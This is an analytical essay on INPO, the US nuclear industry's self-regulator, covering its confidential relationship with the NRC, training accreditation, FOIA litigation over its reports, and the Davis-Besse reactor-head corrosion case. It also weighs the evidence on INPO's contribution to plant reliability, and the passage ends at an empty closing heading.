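INPO's confidentiality does not extend to faults that the law requires a company to report. INPO first tells the company's managers about such a fault, so they can assess and report it themselves. If they do not, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC hears of it.

Under the 2007 agreement, the NRC treated a violation found through an INPO evaluation as if the company had found it. The NRC's enforcement policy is generally more lenient towards violations that companies find for themselves, so a plant had less reason to hide problems from the evaluators.

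The NRC left most of INPO's other criticisms for INPO to pursue. It would step in only over significant safety problems, and only if it had no other reasonable way to meet its legal responsibilities. It also intended to reduce inspections that duplicated INPO's evaluations where it thought this appropriate. A plant could therefore have a serious weakness that broke no rule, and both bodies could know about it without the public finding out.

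### Training, the one task the NRC hands over

Place told Gallier that accreditation of training is the only part of INPO's work directly tied to NRC regulation. Morris, the former NRC official, went further and told Camacho that the NRC had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak." Strictly speaking, the NRC accepts accreditation as a way for a plant to comply with its training rule, and keeps the power to inspect the training. It also examines and licenses individual reactor operators.

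To gain accreditation, a plant first evaluates its own training programmes. A team of INPO staff and employees of other companies then visits the plant and writes a report, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board makes the decision. The board's 16 to 24 members come from the nuclear industry, universities and training departments in other industries. The NRC nominates some of the members, who cannot be NRC staff but have full voting rights.

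Five members of the accrediting board sit on each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. Accreditation is therefore more independent of the companies than INPO's plant ratings, which INPO's own teams decide. The five members can award accreditation, renew it every six years, defer a first award, put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. NRC staff can attend some of the board's meetings, but not its private deliberations.

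A programme on probation keeps its accreditation while the company corrects the weaknesses, but the NRC asks the company to report the change promptly. If a programme loses accreditation, the NRC's inspection guidance calls for periodic federal inspections until the plant regains it. Losing accreditation would be serious for a company because large training programmes are expensive to fix. World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation* reports that trainers had given more than 178,000 hours of instruction at Palisades, a Michigan plant that closed in 2022 and that its new owner set out to restart.

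In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to establish training requirements for nuclear plant workers. The NRC endorsed INPO's programme in March 1985 and decided after a two-year trial that it was effective, according to Entergy's *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation*. But the endorsement was a policy statement, which did not bind the companies. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Congress had meant binding requirements.

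The NRC issued its training rule in April 1993. The rule requires companies to take a systematic approach: analyse each job, design and develop training for it, deliver the training and evaluate the results. When the NRC adopted the rule, it accepted INPO accreditation as a means of compliance, so the lawsuit probably changed everyday practice less than Public Citizen had hoped. The lawsuit's main effect was to give the NRC a rule it could enforce if accreditation failed.

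The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft published in July 2026, keeps this arrangement for large reactors of the current type. INPO has not yet developed an accreditation programme for advanced reactors, and the NRC would have to review and approve one. Start-ups that have held back from INPO must meet the training rule if they apply for the usual NRC licences, whether or not they join, and for now they cannot rely on accreditation to do so.

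### The fight over INPO's reports

The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group within Public Citizen, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NRC for safety reports that INPO had supplied on condition that they stay confidential. INPO had compiled the reports from candid comments and evaluations by plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a legal journal's summary of the case. The NRC refused, and the group sued. After several rounds in the lower courts, the full D.C. Circuit heard the case.

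Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. Since 1974 the D.C. Circuit had treated information as confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. INPO could not easily rely on competitive harm, because its members had already shared their lessons with their competitors. The argument that release would make information harder to obtain was open to the objection that the NRC could order companies to provide it.

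In the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the judges ruled for the NRC by seven to four and set a more generous test for information that companies provide voluntarily. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993) explained to federal agencies how to apply it:

1. The agency decides whether it required the information or the company volunteered it.
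2. If the agency required it, the 1974 test still applies.
3. If the company volunteered it, the agency can withhold it as long as the company would not customarily release it to the public.

INPO's reports met the new test because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not publish them. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had not yet joined the Supreme Court, wrote the dissent. The Court declined to hear the case in March 1993.

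The argument for keeping the reports closed is that employees would be more guarded if they expected their comments to appear in a newspaper or in court, and the NRC and the other plants would then learn less. The NRC could demand documents, but it would have more difficulty getting employees to speak candidly.

However, the test protects documents that an industry habitually withholds, which rewards consistent secrecy. It also lets an agency accept a voluntary copy of a document it could require, and the public then cannot see that copy. The case for secrecy is stronger for employees' comments than for the analysis of a broken valve, which INPO could often publish without identifying anyone.

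The law has since moved further in INPO's favour. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that Exemption 4 covers commercial information, at least when the owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. INPO's agreement with the NRC contains such an assurance.

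### Plans for fewer federal inspections

The NRC is under pressure to inspect less. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to look for more efficient ways to oversee plants. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, went further, telling the agency to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks," as quoted in the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*.

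NRC staff sent the commissioners a first set of recommendations in June 2025, then proposed revising the baseline inspections, the minimum programme that every operating plant receives. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) describes the staff's review of that programme. For each type of inspection, they considered what problems inspectors had found, how much the subject mattered to safety and what might happen if nobody inspected it. They also surveyed inspectors and held public meetings.

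This is a sensible way to look for waste, but an inspection may find little either because it is unnecessary or because plants fix their problems when they know an inspector is coming.

The staff also proposed new criteria for deciding which findings are more than minor. The NRC had already made a related change in May 2025, when it widened a procedure for quickly settling issues of very low safety significance. The procedure now covers cases in which it is unclear whether a plant has broken a requirement. The NRC rated itself red, the worst rating, on completing its baseline inspections in 2025. Aird attributes this to the government shutdown late that year.

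Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended the plan to reduce inspections by saying that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust, and told Camacho that INPO's work makes today's levels of safety and reliability possible. The plants' recent record gives this some support. In its latest annual assessments, as of September 2025, the NRC found that every operating power reactor was running safely. If INPO examines a plant thoroughly, a second inspection of the same subject may add little.

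INPO does not inspect for compliance with the law, and some of its influence comes from the NRC, which Rees calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet." If the NRC intervenes less often, companies might fear it less and find it easier to ignore INPO. INPO has also cut back its large inspections of strong plants. If the NRC does less because INPO is watching, and INPO does less because a plant's results are good, a plant that is deteriorating unnoticed could lose both sets of inspectors at about the same time.

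### Can the public check INPO?

Retire Nine Mile One, a citizens' group campaigning against a reactor in New York State, complained in a letter now in the NRC's files that an industry body had become the industry's watchdog and eliminated the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed. The group asked how many reports INPO had produced on the reactor's owner.

The confidentiality of INPO's plant evaluations matters more when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites the industry's oversight of itself to justify fewer inspections, because people who live near a plant cannot read the evaluations that would show whether that oversight works.

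INPO says it could not evaluate plants as thoroughly if its evaluations were public. It says that frank conversations with plant staff depend on its assurance that it will use the information privately and constructively. If outsiders misused its reports, it argues, members would tell it less and it would find it harder to criticize them candidly. NRC staff, acting on the public's behalf, can read the evaluations and watch INPO's teams at work. The NRC also publishes its own assessment of each plant on its website.

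This answer is fairly persuasive as long as the NRC inspects enough on its own to notice if INPO becomes too lenient. It gets weaker with each inspection the NRC drops because it trusts the industry. The NRC's own judgement can also fail, as it did at Davis-Besse in 2001. The NRC could meet part of the objection without publishing INPO's reports by disclosing each year how many evaluations its staff had read and how often INPO's view of a plant had differed sharply from its own.

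## Davis-Besse: a warning that was shared and not used

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, calls it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The lesson of a 1977 event at the same plant had never reached other operators. Before the 2002 discovery, however, INPO, the NRC and the industry's technical groups had been circulating the relevant warnings for years, and the plant had received them.

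### A hole in the reactor's lid

The lid, or vessel head, was carbon steel 6.63 inches thick. Dozens of narrow tubes called nozzles ran through it, carrying the control rods that regulate the reaction. The cooling water contained boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which also helps control the reaction. A thin stainless steel liner protected the inside of the head from the acid, but the outside was unprotected.

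Sometime in the late 1990s, water began to leak through a long crack in nozzle 3. Most of the water turned to steam and left boric acid behind. Dry boric acid does little harm to hot steel, but tests had shown that a wet solution could eat away about 4 inches of steel a year. A leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure could supply enough water for this corrosion.

The plant shut down on 16 February 2002 to refuel and to inspect the nozzles for cracks. Workers were withdrawing a machine they had used to repair nozzle 3 when the nozzle tipped over, although more than 6 inches of steel should have held it in place. Beside it they found a hole of 20 to 30 square inches all the way through the carbon steel. Only the liner was left to hold back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, which it was not designed to do. NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation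 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) gives the liner's thickness as about 3/8 inch. GAO puts it at less than a third of an inch and adds that the liner had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

If the liner had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor and the emergency systems would have had to replace it. If those systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted and released radioactive material.

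The NRC had estimated the risk in late 2001, when it was deciding whether the plant could put off its inspection. GAO found that the estimate was too low, but still above the level of risk the agency generally accepts. The NRC had considered the chance that a cracked nozzle would fail, but not the chance that leaking acid would corrode the head.

### What people knew beforehand

The NRC set up a task force to find out why nobody had prevented the damage. Its findings, in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, include a long record of earlier warnings. Plants had been reporting corrosion from leaking coolant for more than 30 years. The NRC issued 17 notices, letters and bulletins on boric acid leaks and corrosion between 1980 and early 2002, and INPO issued 18 documents between 1981 and 2002, mostly about how corrosive the acid is. The most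 important warnings were these:

| Date | Warning | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Boric acid corrodes the vessel heads at two American plants, Turkey Point and Salem | The NRC sent the details to the industry but required no action. Davis-Besse staff interviewed in 2002 were generally unaware of them. |
| 1988 | The NRC asks plants for programmes to control boric acid corrosion | Davis-Besse started one in 1989. NRC auditors recommended formal training and written inspection records, but the company later found no evidence that it had acted on either point. |
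| 1991 | A nozzle cracks and leaks at Bugey, in France | The French regulator demanded closer inspections. American industry groups judged the danger low, and the NRC largely agreed. In 1993 INPO sent operators a detailed account and asked them to look for better ways to detect cracks. |
| 1992–93 | A pipe joint leaks at Davis-Besse | The plant ran for about another year before repairing it. An NRC inspector recalled that the acid had eaten more than an inch into the steel. |
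| 1996 | Engineers at Davis-Besse see rust-coloured deposits on the vessel head | Their report stayed open for nearly three years. The plant closed it partly on the assumption that dry acid was harmless. |
| 1997 | The NRC asks plants how they will manage cracked nozzles | Davis-Besse adopted an industry programme and planned no detailed inspection of its nozzles until 2002. |
| 1998 | Acid destroys one nut on a Davis-Besse valve and dissolves 93 percent of another | The NRC cited the plant for a violation, and the plant gave some of its staff an hour of training. |
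| 1998–2001 | Boric acid clogs air coolers and radiation-monitor filters inside the reactor building | Plant managers and NRC inspectors knew. Staff cleaned the coolers 28 times without finding the source. |
| April 2000 | Red-brown deposits spill from openings around the vessel head | The plant removed some of them and restarted. The NRC's senior inspector at the site knew of deposits on the head but did not tell his supervisor. |
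| Spring 2001 | Oconee, a plant with reactors from the same manufacturer, finds cracks running around several nozzles | The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect by 31 December. Davis-Besse asked to wait. |

In May 2001, an engineer from Davis-Besse told an industry workshop what the plant had learned from the corroded valve. One lesson was that staff had not recognised red-brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion. The engineer's last slide read, "May your boric acid always be white!" A year earlier, plant staff had filmed large red-brown deposits on the vessel head.

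### Information that did not arrive

Some information did get lost. The NRC described the corroded heads at Turkey Point and Salem in a notice that required no reply, but left those details out of the 1988 letter that plants had to answer. An NRC official's trip report from November 1991 mentioned a crack running around a nozzle at Bugey. Such cracks are especially dangerous because the nozzle can break off. Yet when Oconee found them ten years later, the NRC treated the problem as essentially new. Some NRC staff also knew about the tests showing corrosion of 4 inches a year, but most did not.

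More often, a warning reached the company but not the people who needed it. In 1993 the group representing owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors reported that leaking nozzles could corrode the head. One Davis-Besse engineer had never read the report, and another, who had been responsible for evaluating corrosion, did not remember that the report discussed it. The owners' group sent its reports to members but did not check how members used them. Staff turnover made the problem worse, as 11 of the plant's 21 system engineers had less than three years' experience in that kind of job.

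After the valve incident, the plant's training course covered the signs of corrosion, and its final test included a question about them. Some people who took the course still did not understand what red-brown deposits meant.

### Information that people did not believe

The most damaging mistake was the engineers' plausible theory that any leaking water would boil away and leave harmless dry crystals, because the vessel head was hotter than 500°F when the reactor was running. This belief was common in the industry and at the NRC, although other plants had found wet acid and severe corrosion where they expected dry deposits.

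Staff also had a convenient explanation for the deposits. Bolted joints above the head had leaked for years, and they assumed the acid had dripped from these joints. But the deposits kept growing even though they found no leaking joints in 1996 and only minor leaks in 1998, which should have made them suspect the nozzles.

In 1993 the industry offered reassurance on the grounds that plants would see a leak long before it did serious damage. The owners' group thought corrosion would take six years to use up the safety margin. But Davis-Besse could not carry out the inspections this argument required. Staff had to push a camera through small holes at the base of the structure around the head, and in 1996 an engineer wrote that they could see only 50 to 60 percent of the surface. Nozzle 3 was near the centre, which they could not see properly. By 2000 the deposits were blocking the camera.

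French regulators had concluded that nobody could credibly predict which nozzles would crack, and they required plants to remove the insulation and examine the metal with instruments that could find cracks before they leaked. French operators eventually found it cheaper to replace the heads than to keep inspecting them. American companies and the NRC continued to rely on predictions. Notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) describe Davis-Besse as "banking on another 5-years" beyond the point where Oconee had found cracks.

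The clogged filters in the plant's leak-detection monitors are an even clearer case of evidence that people explained away. Staff had normally changed the filters monthly, but from late 1998 they had to change them weekly and sometimes daily. In 1999 a laboratory found rust in the filters and said that it "probably was formed from a very small steam leak." The plant installed equipment to clean the air, moved the monitors' sampling points, and got the NRC's permission to relax a rule that could force a shutdown when the monitors were out of service, but none of these measures addressed the leak.

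### Information that was expensive to act on

Some people at Davis-Besse knew that the head was dirty and hard to inspect, but the plant put off the remedies. In 1990 it considered cutting larger access openings around the head. It cancelled the project in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost. Between 1991 and 2001 the plant cut its engineering staff from 218 to 123.

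The refuelling shutdown in 2000 offered the best chance to find the hole early. Workers washed the head with pressurised hot water, but someone removed the equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge of the job. Thick deposits remained near the centre. One manager told the task force that the schedule had influenced the decision not to finish. The plant's auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" after reading a report about it, without looking at the head or watching the videotapes.

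The last chance came in late 2001. By the end of November, every other plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had found cracked nozzles. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown, scheduled for the end of March 2002. It argued that waiting was safe and would reduce workers' exposure to radiation. The NRC had begun preparing an order to close the plant by 31 December, but then agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February.

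FirstEnergy told the NRC that boric acid still hid some of the nozzles. But the company showed officials pictures of fairly clean nozzles, not the videotapes of the red-brown deposits. So in this case the owner both withheld information and failed to act on it. The NRC could have asked for the tapes, but it did not independently check the results of earlier inspections.

Disbelief is hard to separate from the desire to save money. A manager who thinks dry acid is harmless will see little risk in stopping a cleaning job early, and a manager under pressure to restart a reactor has a reason to accept that theory. The case differs from the invented example of the thirty companies, in which a safety measure benefited everyone except the company that paid for it. FirstEnergy gained about seven weeks of operation by delaying the inspection, then lost two years while the plant was shut for repairs.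 A proper inspection would have been in the company's interest, but its managers misjudged the danger.

### Why outsiders did not step in

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the plant for not giving safety problems enough attention, and blamed the plant, the NRC and the industry for not following up on operating experience. It also found that the NRC had failed to connect the unexplained leak, the rust in the filters and the deposits on the head, all of which its inspectors at the site knew about.

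The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and was busy with more troubled plants. In 1999, when the filters were clogging most often, it spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant, compared with an average of 2,558 at similar sites in the region. It had a procedure for inspecting boric acid programmes but never used it at Davis-Besse, and cancelled it in 2001 because inspectors rarely used it anywhere. Also in 1999, to work more efficiently, the NRC abolished the office it had created after Three Mile Island to study operating experience. These decisions are a warning for the NRC's current plans to reduce inspections, because an inspection may be necessary even if inspectors seldom carry it out.

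INPO seems to have missed the problem too. Its rating of Davis-Besse is private, but INPO said in 2007 that no plant had received a 5, the worst grade, for more than a decade. Acid was eating through the vessel head for several of those years, so Davis-Besse cannot have been rated 5 during that time.

INPO already had a suitable way to investigate, which was to send specialist teams to plants. It had done this for steam generators since 1996 and for the vessels of another type of reactor since 2001, but it did not start such visits for boric acid corrosion until 2003. Its 1993 account of the French crack had asked operators to improve their inspections, but a specialist who looked at Davis-Besse's vessel head would have seen that the request had led to little improvement there.

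### Penalties and new inspections

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects so that prosecutors would defer criminal charges. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. Prosecutors also charged three individuals. Courts convicted two, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, of concealing facts and making false statements, and sentenced them to probation and fines. A jury acquitted the third.

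What people at the plant had known remained in dispute. The NRC banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years, but a licensing board overturned the ban because it was not convinced that he knew his information was false. The NRC upheld the board's decision, although an appeals court had left his criminal conviction in place.

INPO responded with Significant Operating Experience Report 02-4. Its three main recommendations were that every plant discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, periodically assess its own respect for safety, and resolve any abnormal conditions that staff could not readily explain. The last would have applied directly to the rust in the filters. INPO's teams checked how each American plant had responded, and WANO republished the report for its own members. In 2004 the industry also drew up principles for a strong safety culture, which INPO added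 to its evaluation criteria the following year.

The specialist visits that began in 2003 examined how each plant inspected its reactor for corrosion and cracks, and how it responded to small unexplained leaks. Each team included industry experts and normally spent a week preparing and a week at the plant. By 2007, INPO reported that plants were finding damage before leaks occurred and pursuing minor leaks more aggressively.

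Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC ordered vulnerable plants to examine the surface of the vessel head and to use methods that could find cracks before they leaked. It also set up a new group to collect and study operating experience, five years after abolishing the old office. But it rejected GAO's advice to develop better ways of spotting deteriorating plants and to write guidance on when to order a shutdown.

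Davis-Besse restarted in 2004 with a replacement vessel head. In 2010, an inspection the NRC now required found flaws in 24 of the new nozzles. Small amounts of boric acid had reached the head but had not weakened it. The NRC said that without the inspection, the cracking could have led to a situation like the one in 2002.

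## How much of the improvement in American nuclear plants was INPO's doing

American nuclear plants have become more reliable since INPO began work, but the NRC, the plants' owners and the electricity market also changed over that period, and any of them could have contributed. INPO's failure to catch the corroding vessel head at Davis-Besse does not show whether INPO made other plants safer, because Davis-Besse is only one plant out of dozens.

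### The record since 1980

The most common measure of reliability is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. INPO reported in 2007 that in the early 1980s the typical plant had a capacity factor of 63 percent and six automatic scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) a year. INPO's account in the NRC's 2026 report extends the record to the end of 2024.

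| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Capacity factor of 63% at the typical plant | Median capacity factor above 91% | Median capability factor above 93% |
| Automatic scrams | Six a year at the typical plant | None at most plants | Rising in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years |
| Workers' total radiation dose | High | Lower by a factor of 7 | Near the record low |
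| Industrial accidents | Numerous | Lower by a factor of 7 | Near the record low |

The capability factor excludes losses that plant managers cannot control, such as grid problems, so it tends to be slightly higher than the capacity factor. The gain in output since 2007 is therefore small, and most of the improvement had happened by then.

More serious events have been harder to reduce. INPO and its members want to halve the number of "consequential events" caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering from the 2021 level, but INPO says this is proving difficult. The NRC still rates most reactors highly. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, for 2025, the agency placed 90 of 95 reactors in the top of its five categories and the rest in the second.

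### Other reasons for the improvement

The NRC's response to Three Mile Island was at least as large as the industry's. In its 1980 action plan, the agency called for redesigned control rooms and more training. It also inspected plants more often, demanded more detailed reports of faults, and in the late 1980s kept several plants shut for years. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment in stricter regulation, because it suddenly and permanently increased the NRC's scrutiny. Supporters of INPO could cite the same contrast between the years before and after 1979 as evidence of INPO's effect.

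Some evidence for the regulator's influence does not depend on this contrast. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors with longer operating licence reviews had fewer reportable safety events once they were running. The result holds under many statistical controls, and INPO membership cannot explain it, since all the operators belonged. However, reactors with long reviews may have differed in ways that the controls did not capture.

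Plants also tend to improve with age, as staff learn how to run them and fix early faults. An industry's average performance also rises when its worst plants close, even if no other plant improves.

Some changes raise the capacity factor without making a plant safer. One is refuelling less often. Plants refuel every 12 to 24 months, and if refuelling takes 50 days, a plant that does it every year loses about 14 percent of its potential output, while one that does it every two years loses about 7 percent. Another is doing more maintenance while the reactor is running, for which the NRC's 1996 Maintenance Rule laid the basis. *Nuclear Maintenance*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, notes that capacity factors rose from about 80 to about 90 percent soon afterwards.

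Finally, about half of the country's reactors changed hands after 1998, and the new owners earned more if their plants ran more.

### Outages before and after the accident

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, provide the best evidence on the early years. They studied all 47 reactors above 200 megawatts that entered commercial operation before 1976. They divided each reactor's history from 1976 to 1991 into stretches of continuous operation, 5,349 in all, and recorded whether each ended in a planned or an unplanned outage. About 70 percent of unplanned outages began with a scram. A scram at high power puts great stress on equipment and relies on safety systems that might fail.

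Simply counting outages can be misleading. A plant that is shut for most of the year has few opportunities for an unplanned outage, and the risk is high in the first days after a restart. David and his coauthors therefore estimated a hazard rate, which is the risk of an unplanned outage at a given moment for a plant that has kept running until then. In simplified form, their model is:

risk after *t* days of running = baseline risk after *t* days × plant's factor for the period × adjustment for recent maintenance

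The analysis uses the same baseline for every plant. It adjusts for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the previous shutdown, and whether the plant is in its first year. Each plant has a separate factor for each of three periods, and comparing these factors shows whether it improved.

| Period | Average risk (1976–79 = 1) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 1 | – |
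| 1980–85 | 0.80 | 0.73–0.87 |
| 1986–91 | 0.51 | 0.46–0.56 |

The risk of an unplanned outage fell by a fifth in the first six years after the accident and by about half in the longer run. Between the first and last periods, it fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 of the 47 reactors and rose significantly at none.

The study casts doubt on two of the rival explanations, at least up to 1991. Because it compares each reactor with its own past, the closure of weak plants cannot account for much of the fall. Later closures may also have made little difference to this measure, since the seven of the 47 reactors that closed permanently between 1989 and 1998 had an average risk of about 0.54 in 1986–91, only slightly worse than the 0.51 for the whole group. Learning with age also fits poorly, because earlier research had found that plants' performance improves much more slowly after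 about ten years, but these plants improved faster as they entered their second decade.

David and colleagues also found that the worst plants improved most. Among the 15 reactors with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest risk. They argue that one would expect this if INPO and the NRC concentrated on weak plants, which could copy methods already in use at better ones.

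However, a plant with a very bad record in one period will often do better in the next by chance. David and colleagues reject this explanation because chance alone would also have made the best plants worse, and their records did not decline. But a general improvement across the industry could have cancelled out that expected decline. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence for targeted pressure than they suggest, though average risk clearly fell.

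Management quality seems to have mattered a good deal. The sample included 11 sets of reactors that shared a site and an operator, and in ten of them the reactors did not differ significantly in outage risk. Yet similar reactors run by different companies could perform very differently. Before the accident, Brunswick 2 in North Carolina had four times the outage risk of Cooper Station in Nebraska, although they were close in size and age and had the same manufacturer. This makes it more plausible that INPO had an effect, because its teams assess management and pass on good practice between companies. But the NRC was also pressing managers to improve. David and colleagues say they cannot determine definitively how much the reforms contributed, and they do not try to divide the credit between INPO and the NRC.

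### What happened when companies sold their reactors

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned every American power reactor. State regulators set electricity prices high enough to cover a utility's costs and give it a return on its investment, so running a reactor well brought the company little extra profit. Some states tried to change this with incentive schemes, which covered sixty reactors in sixteen states by the end of 1990 and had mixed results.

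Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. These companies had a strong reason to avoid shutdowns. Davis and Wolfram calculated that a two-reactor, 2,000-megawatt plant would earn another $52 million a year by raising its capacity factor from 80 to 85 percent. Nearly all of this would be profit, because nuclear fuel is cheap and the plant pays its staff whether or not it is running.

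Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, using 40 years of monthly data. They found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, mostly because outages became shorter and less frequent. The sales also brought many reactors under a few large owners, but Davis and Wolfram found that this explained very little of the gain.

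Better output could have come at the expense of safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested this with a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change at unsold reactors from the change at sold ones over the same period. She measured unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety appeared to improve at the sold reactors on each of these measures, but the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

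Later work weakened the evidence for an improvement. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems with the methods and data in this area of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that the sales did not noticeably harm day-to-day safety. King and Lenox thought INPO had succeeded partly because regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, but measured safety did not get worse in the half of the industry that later began to compete. Hausman warns that this result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and might not hold for a plant about to shut down permanently.

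These studies can measure the effect of changing a reactor's owner, but not the effect of INPO. INPO worked with both sold and unsold reactors, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes most of any effect INPO had on both.

Hausman gives the increase in output after a reactor was sold as 10 percentage points. Since fewer than half the reactors changed hands, the sales would have added about 5 points to the industry's average capacity factor. That average rose by about 28 points between the early 1980s and 2007, so most of the rise must have had other causes.

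### Why INPO's own effect is so hard to measure

Researchers cannot do the ideal study, comparing American plants that belonged to INPO with similar plants that did not, because every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies only because many companies did not join.

The next best approach would be to compare plants that INPO treated differently, for example by checking whether a plant improved faster after a poor rating than a similar plant with a slightly better one. But the ratings are secret. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* praises INPO's combination of private ratings and public results, though the secrecy leaves researchers with no record of the pressure INPO applied to each plant.

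The timing also does little to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because the NRC changed course at almost the same time. The NRC even shared operating experience, which was INPO's speciality. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes how the NRC already sent plants notices about faults before 1979 and expanded the programme after the accident.

Camacho's article on INPO cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study as finding that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The study appears to be a master's thesis, Khan (1998), *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. Khan built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry, then connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Such a simulation can show how better information might reduce shutdowns and how long that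 might take. But it cannot establish that INPO caused the improvement at real plants, because the result depends on how much the modeller assumes that plants learn from INPO.

INPO cites problems that became less common after it intervened. In 2016 it noticed an increase in events involving weaknesses in operators' basic skills. It made more than 20 special visits over the next two years and issued a report to the industry, and it says that performance improved. Such examples are weak evidence of INPO's effect because it intervenes when a problem is unusually frequent, and many such increases subside without any intervention.

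INPO's work on main generators, which turn a plant's mechanical power into electricity, is slightly more informative because INPO paused the work. Generator failures that cut output or prolonged a shutdown doubled between 1999 and 2003, and INPO began special visits in 2004. It suspended the visits once performance had improved, but generator problems increased again and INPO resumed its monitoring in 2016. A relapse would be expected if the visits had been working, but this is only one case, and the equipment was also getting older.

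Reactors in much of the world became more reliable during the 1990s, which suggests that American plants would have improved somewhat without INPO. Japanese plants already had far fewer scrams than American ones in the early 1980s, when Japan had no equivalent of INPO. But American plants started with more room to improve. Foreign operators are also a poor control group for the later years, because they shared information through WANO after 1989 and some took part in INPO's international programme.

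### Reliability and the risk of a meltdown

Even if INPO deserved all the credit for better reliability, that would not show how much it reduced the risk of a serious accident. Reliability is somewhat related to safety, because every avoided malfunction is one fewer chance for several things to go wrong at once, and a plant with few breakdowns is probably well maintained. But a plant can run smoothly while a dangerous fault goes unnoticed.

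The clearest example is Three Mile Island. The reactor next to the one that melted had the same flaw in its relief valve, but it had the lowest outage risk of all 47 reactors in the study by David and colleagues, a quarter of the average before the accident.

Peach Bottom, which INPO described as an embarrassment to the industry, also looked respectable on this measure. The outage risk of its Unit 3 fell significantly after 1979, to about 0.68 in 1980–85, compared with an average of 0.80 for all the reactors. Yet by the end of that period INPO had seen the company's performance declining. People who watched the crews at work could have noticed the inattention in the control room sooner than someone who only counted outages.

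Some practices that raise a plant's capacity factor can make it less safe. When staff do maintenance with the reactor running, they may take safety equipment apart, so it is unavailable if an accident happens. A company might also keep a reactor running when it ought to shut it down, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse. David and colleagues thought it unlikely that American plants had reduced their outages by tolerating more abnormal conditions, because automatic systems trigger most scrams and the NRC was watching closely. This reasoning works for sudden malfunctions, but it does not cover slow damage such as corrosion, which may not trigger any automatic system.

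The accident record is too short to show whether the risk of a meltdown fell, let alone how much INPO contributed. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the Three Mile Island accident, and they have run for roughly 4,500 since without another meltdown. Suppose each reactor's yearly risk had never changed and one meltdown was going to happen in those 5,000 reactor-years. The chance of it happening in the first 500 would be one in ten, which is low but not low enough to rule out an unchanged risk.

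The record since 1979 also does not show that the risk is now very small. By a standard statistical rule, 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown are compatible with a risk as high as 3 in 4,500, or 1 in 1,500 a year for each reactor. With 95 reactors, that would mean a meltdown about every 16 years. The true risk may well be much lower, but the evidence for that has to come from engineering analysis and near misses. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* makes a related point with the example of a car that slows from 90 to 75 miles an hour in a school zone, which is safer but still not safe enough.

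### How much credit INPO deserves

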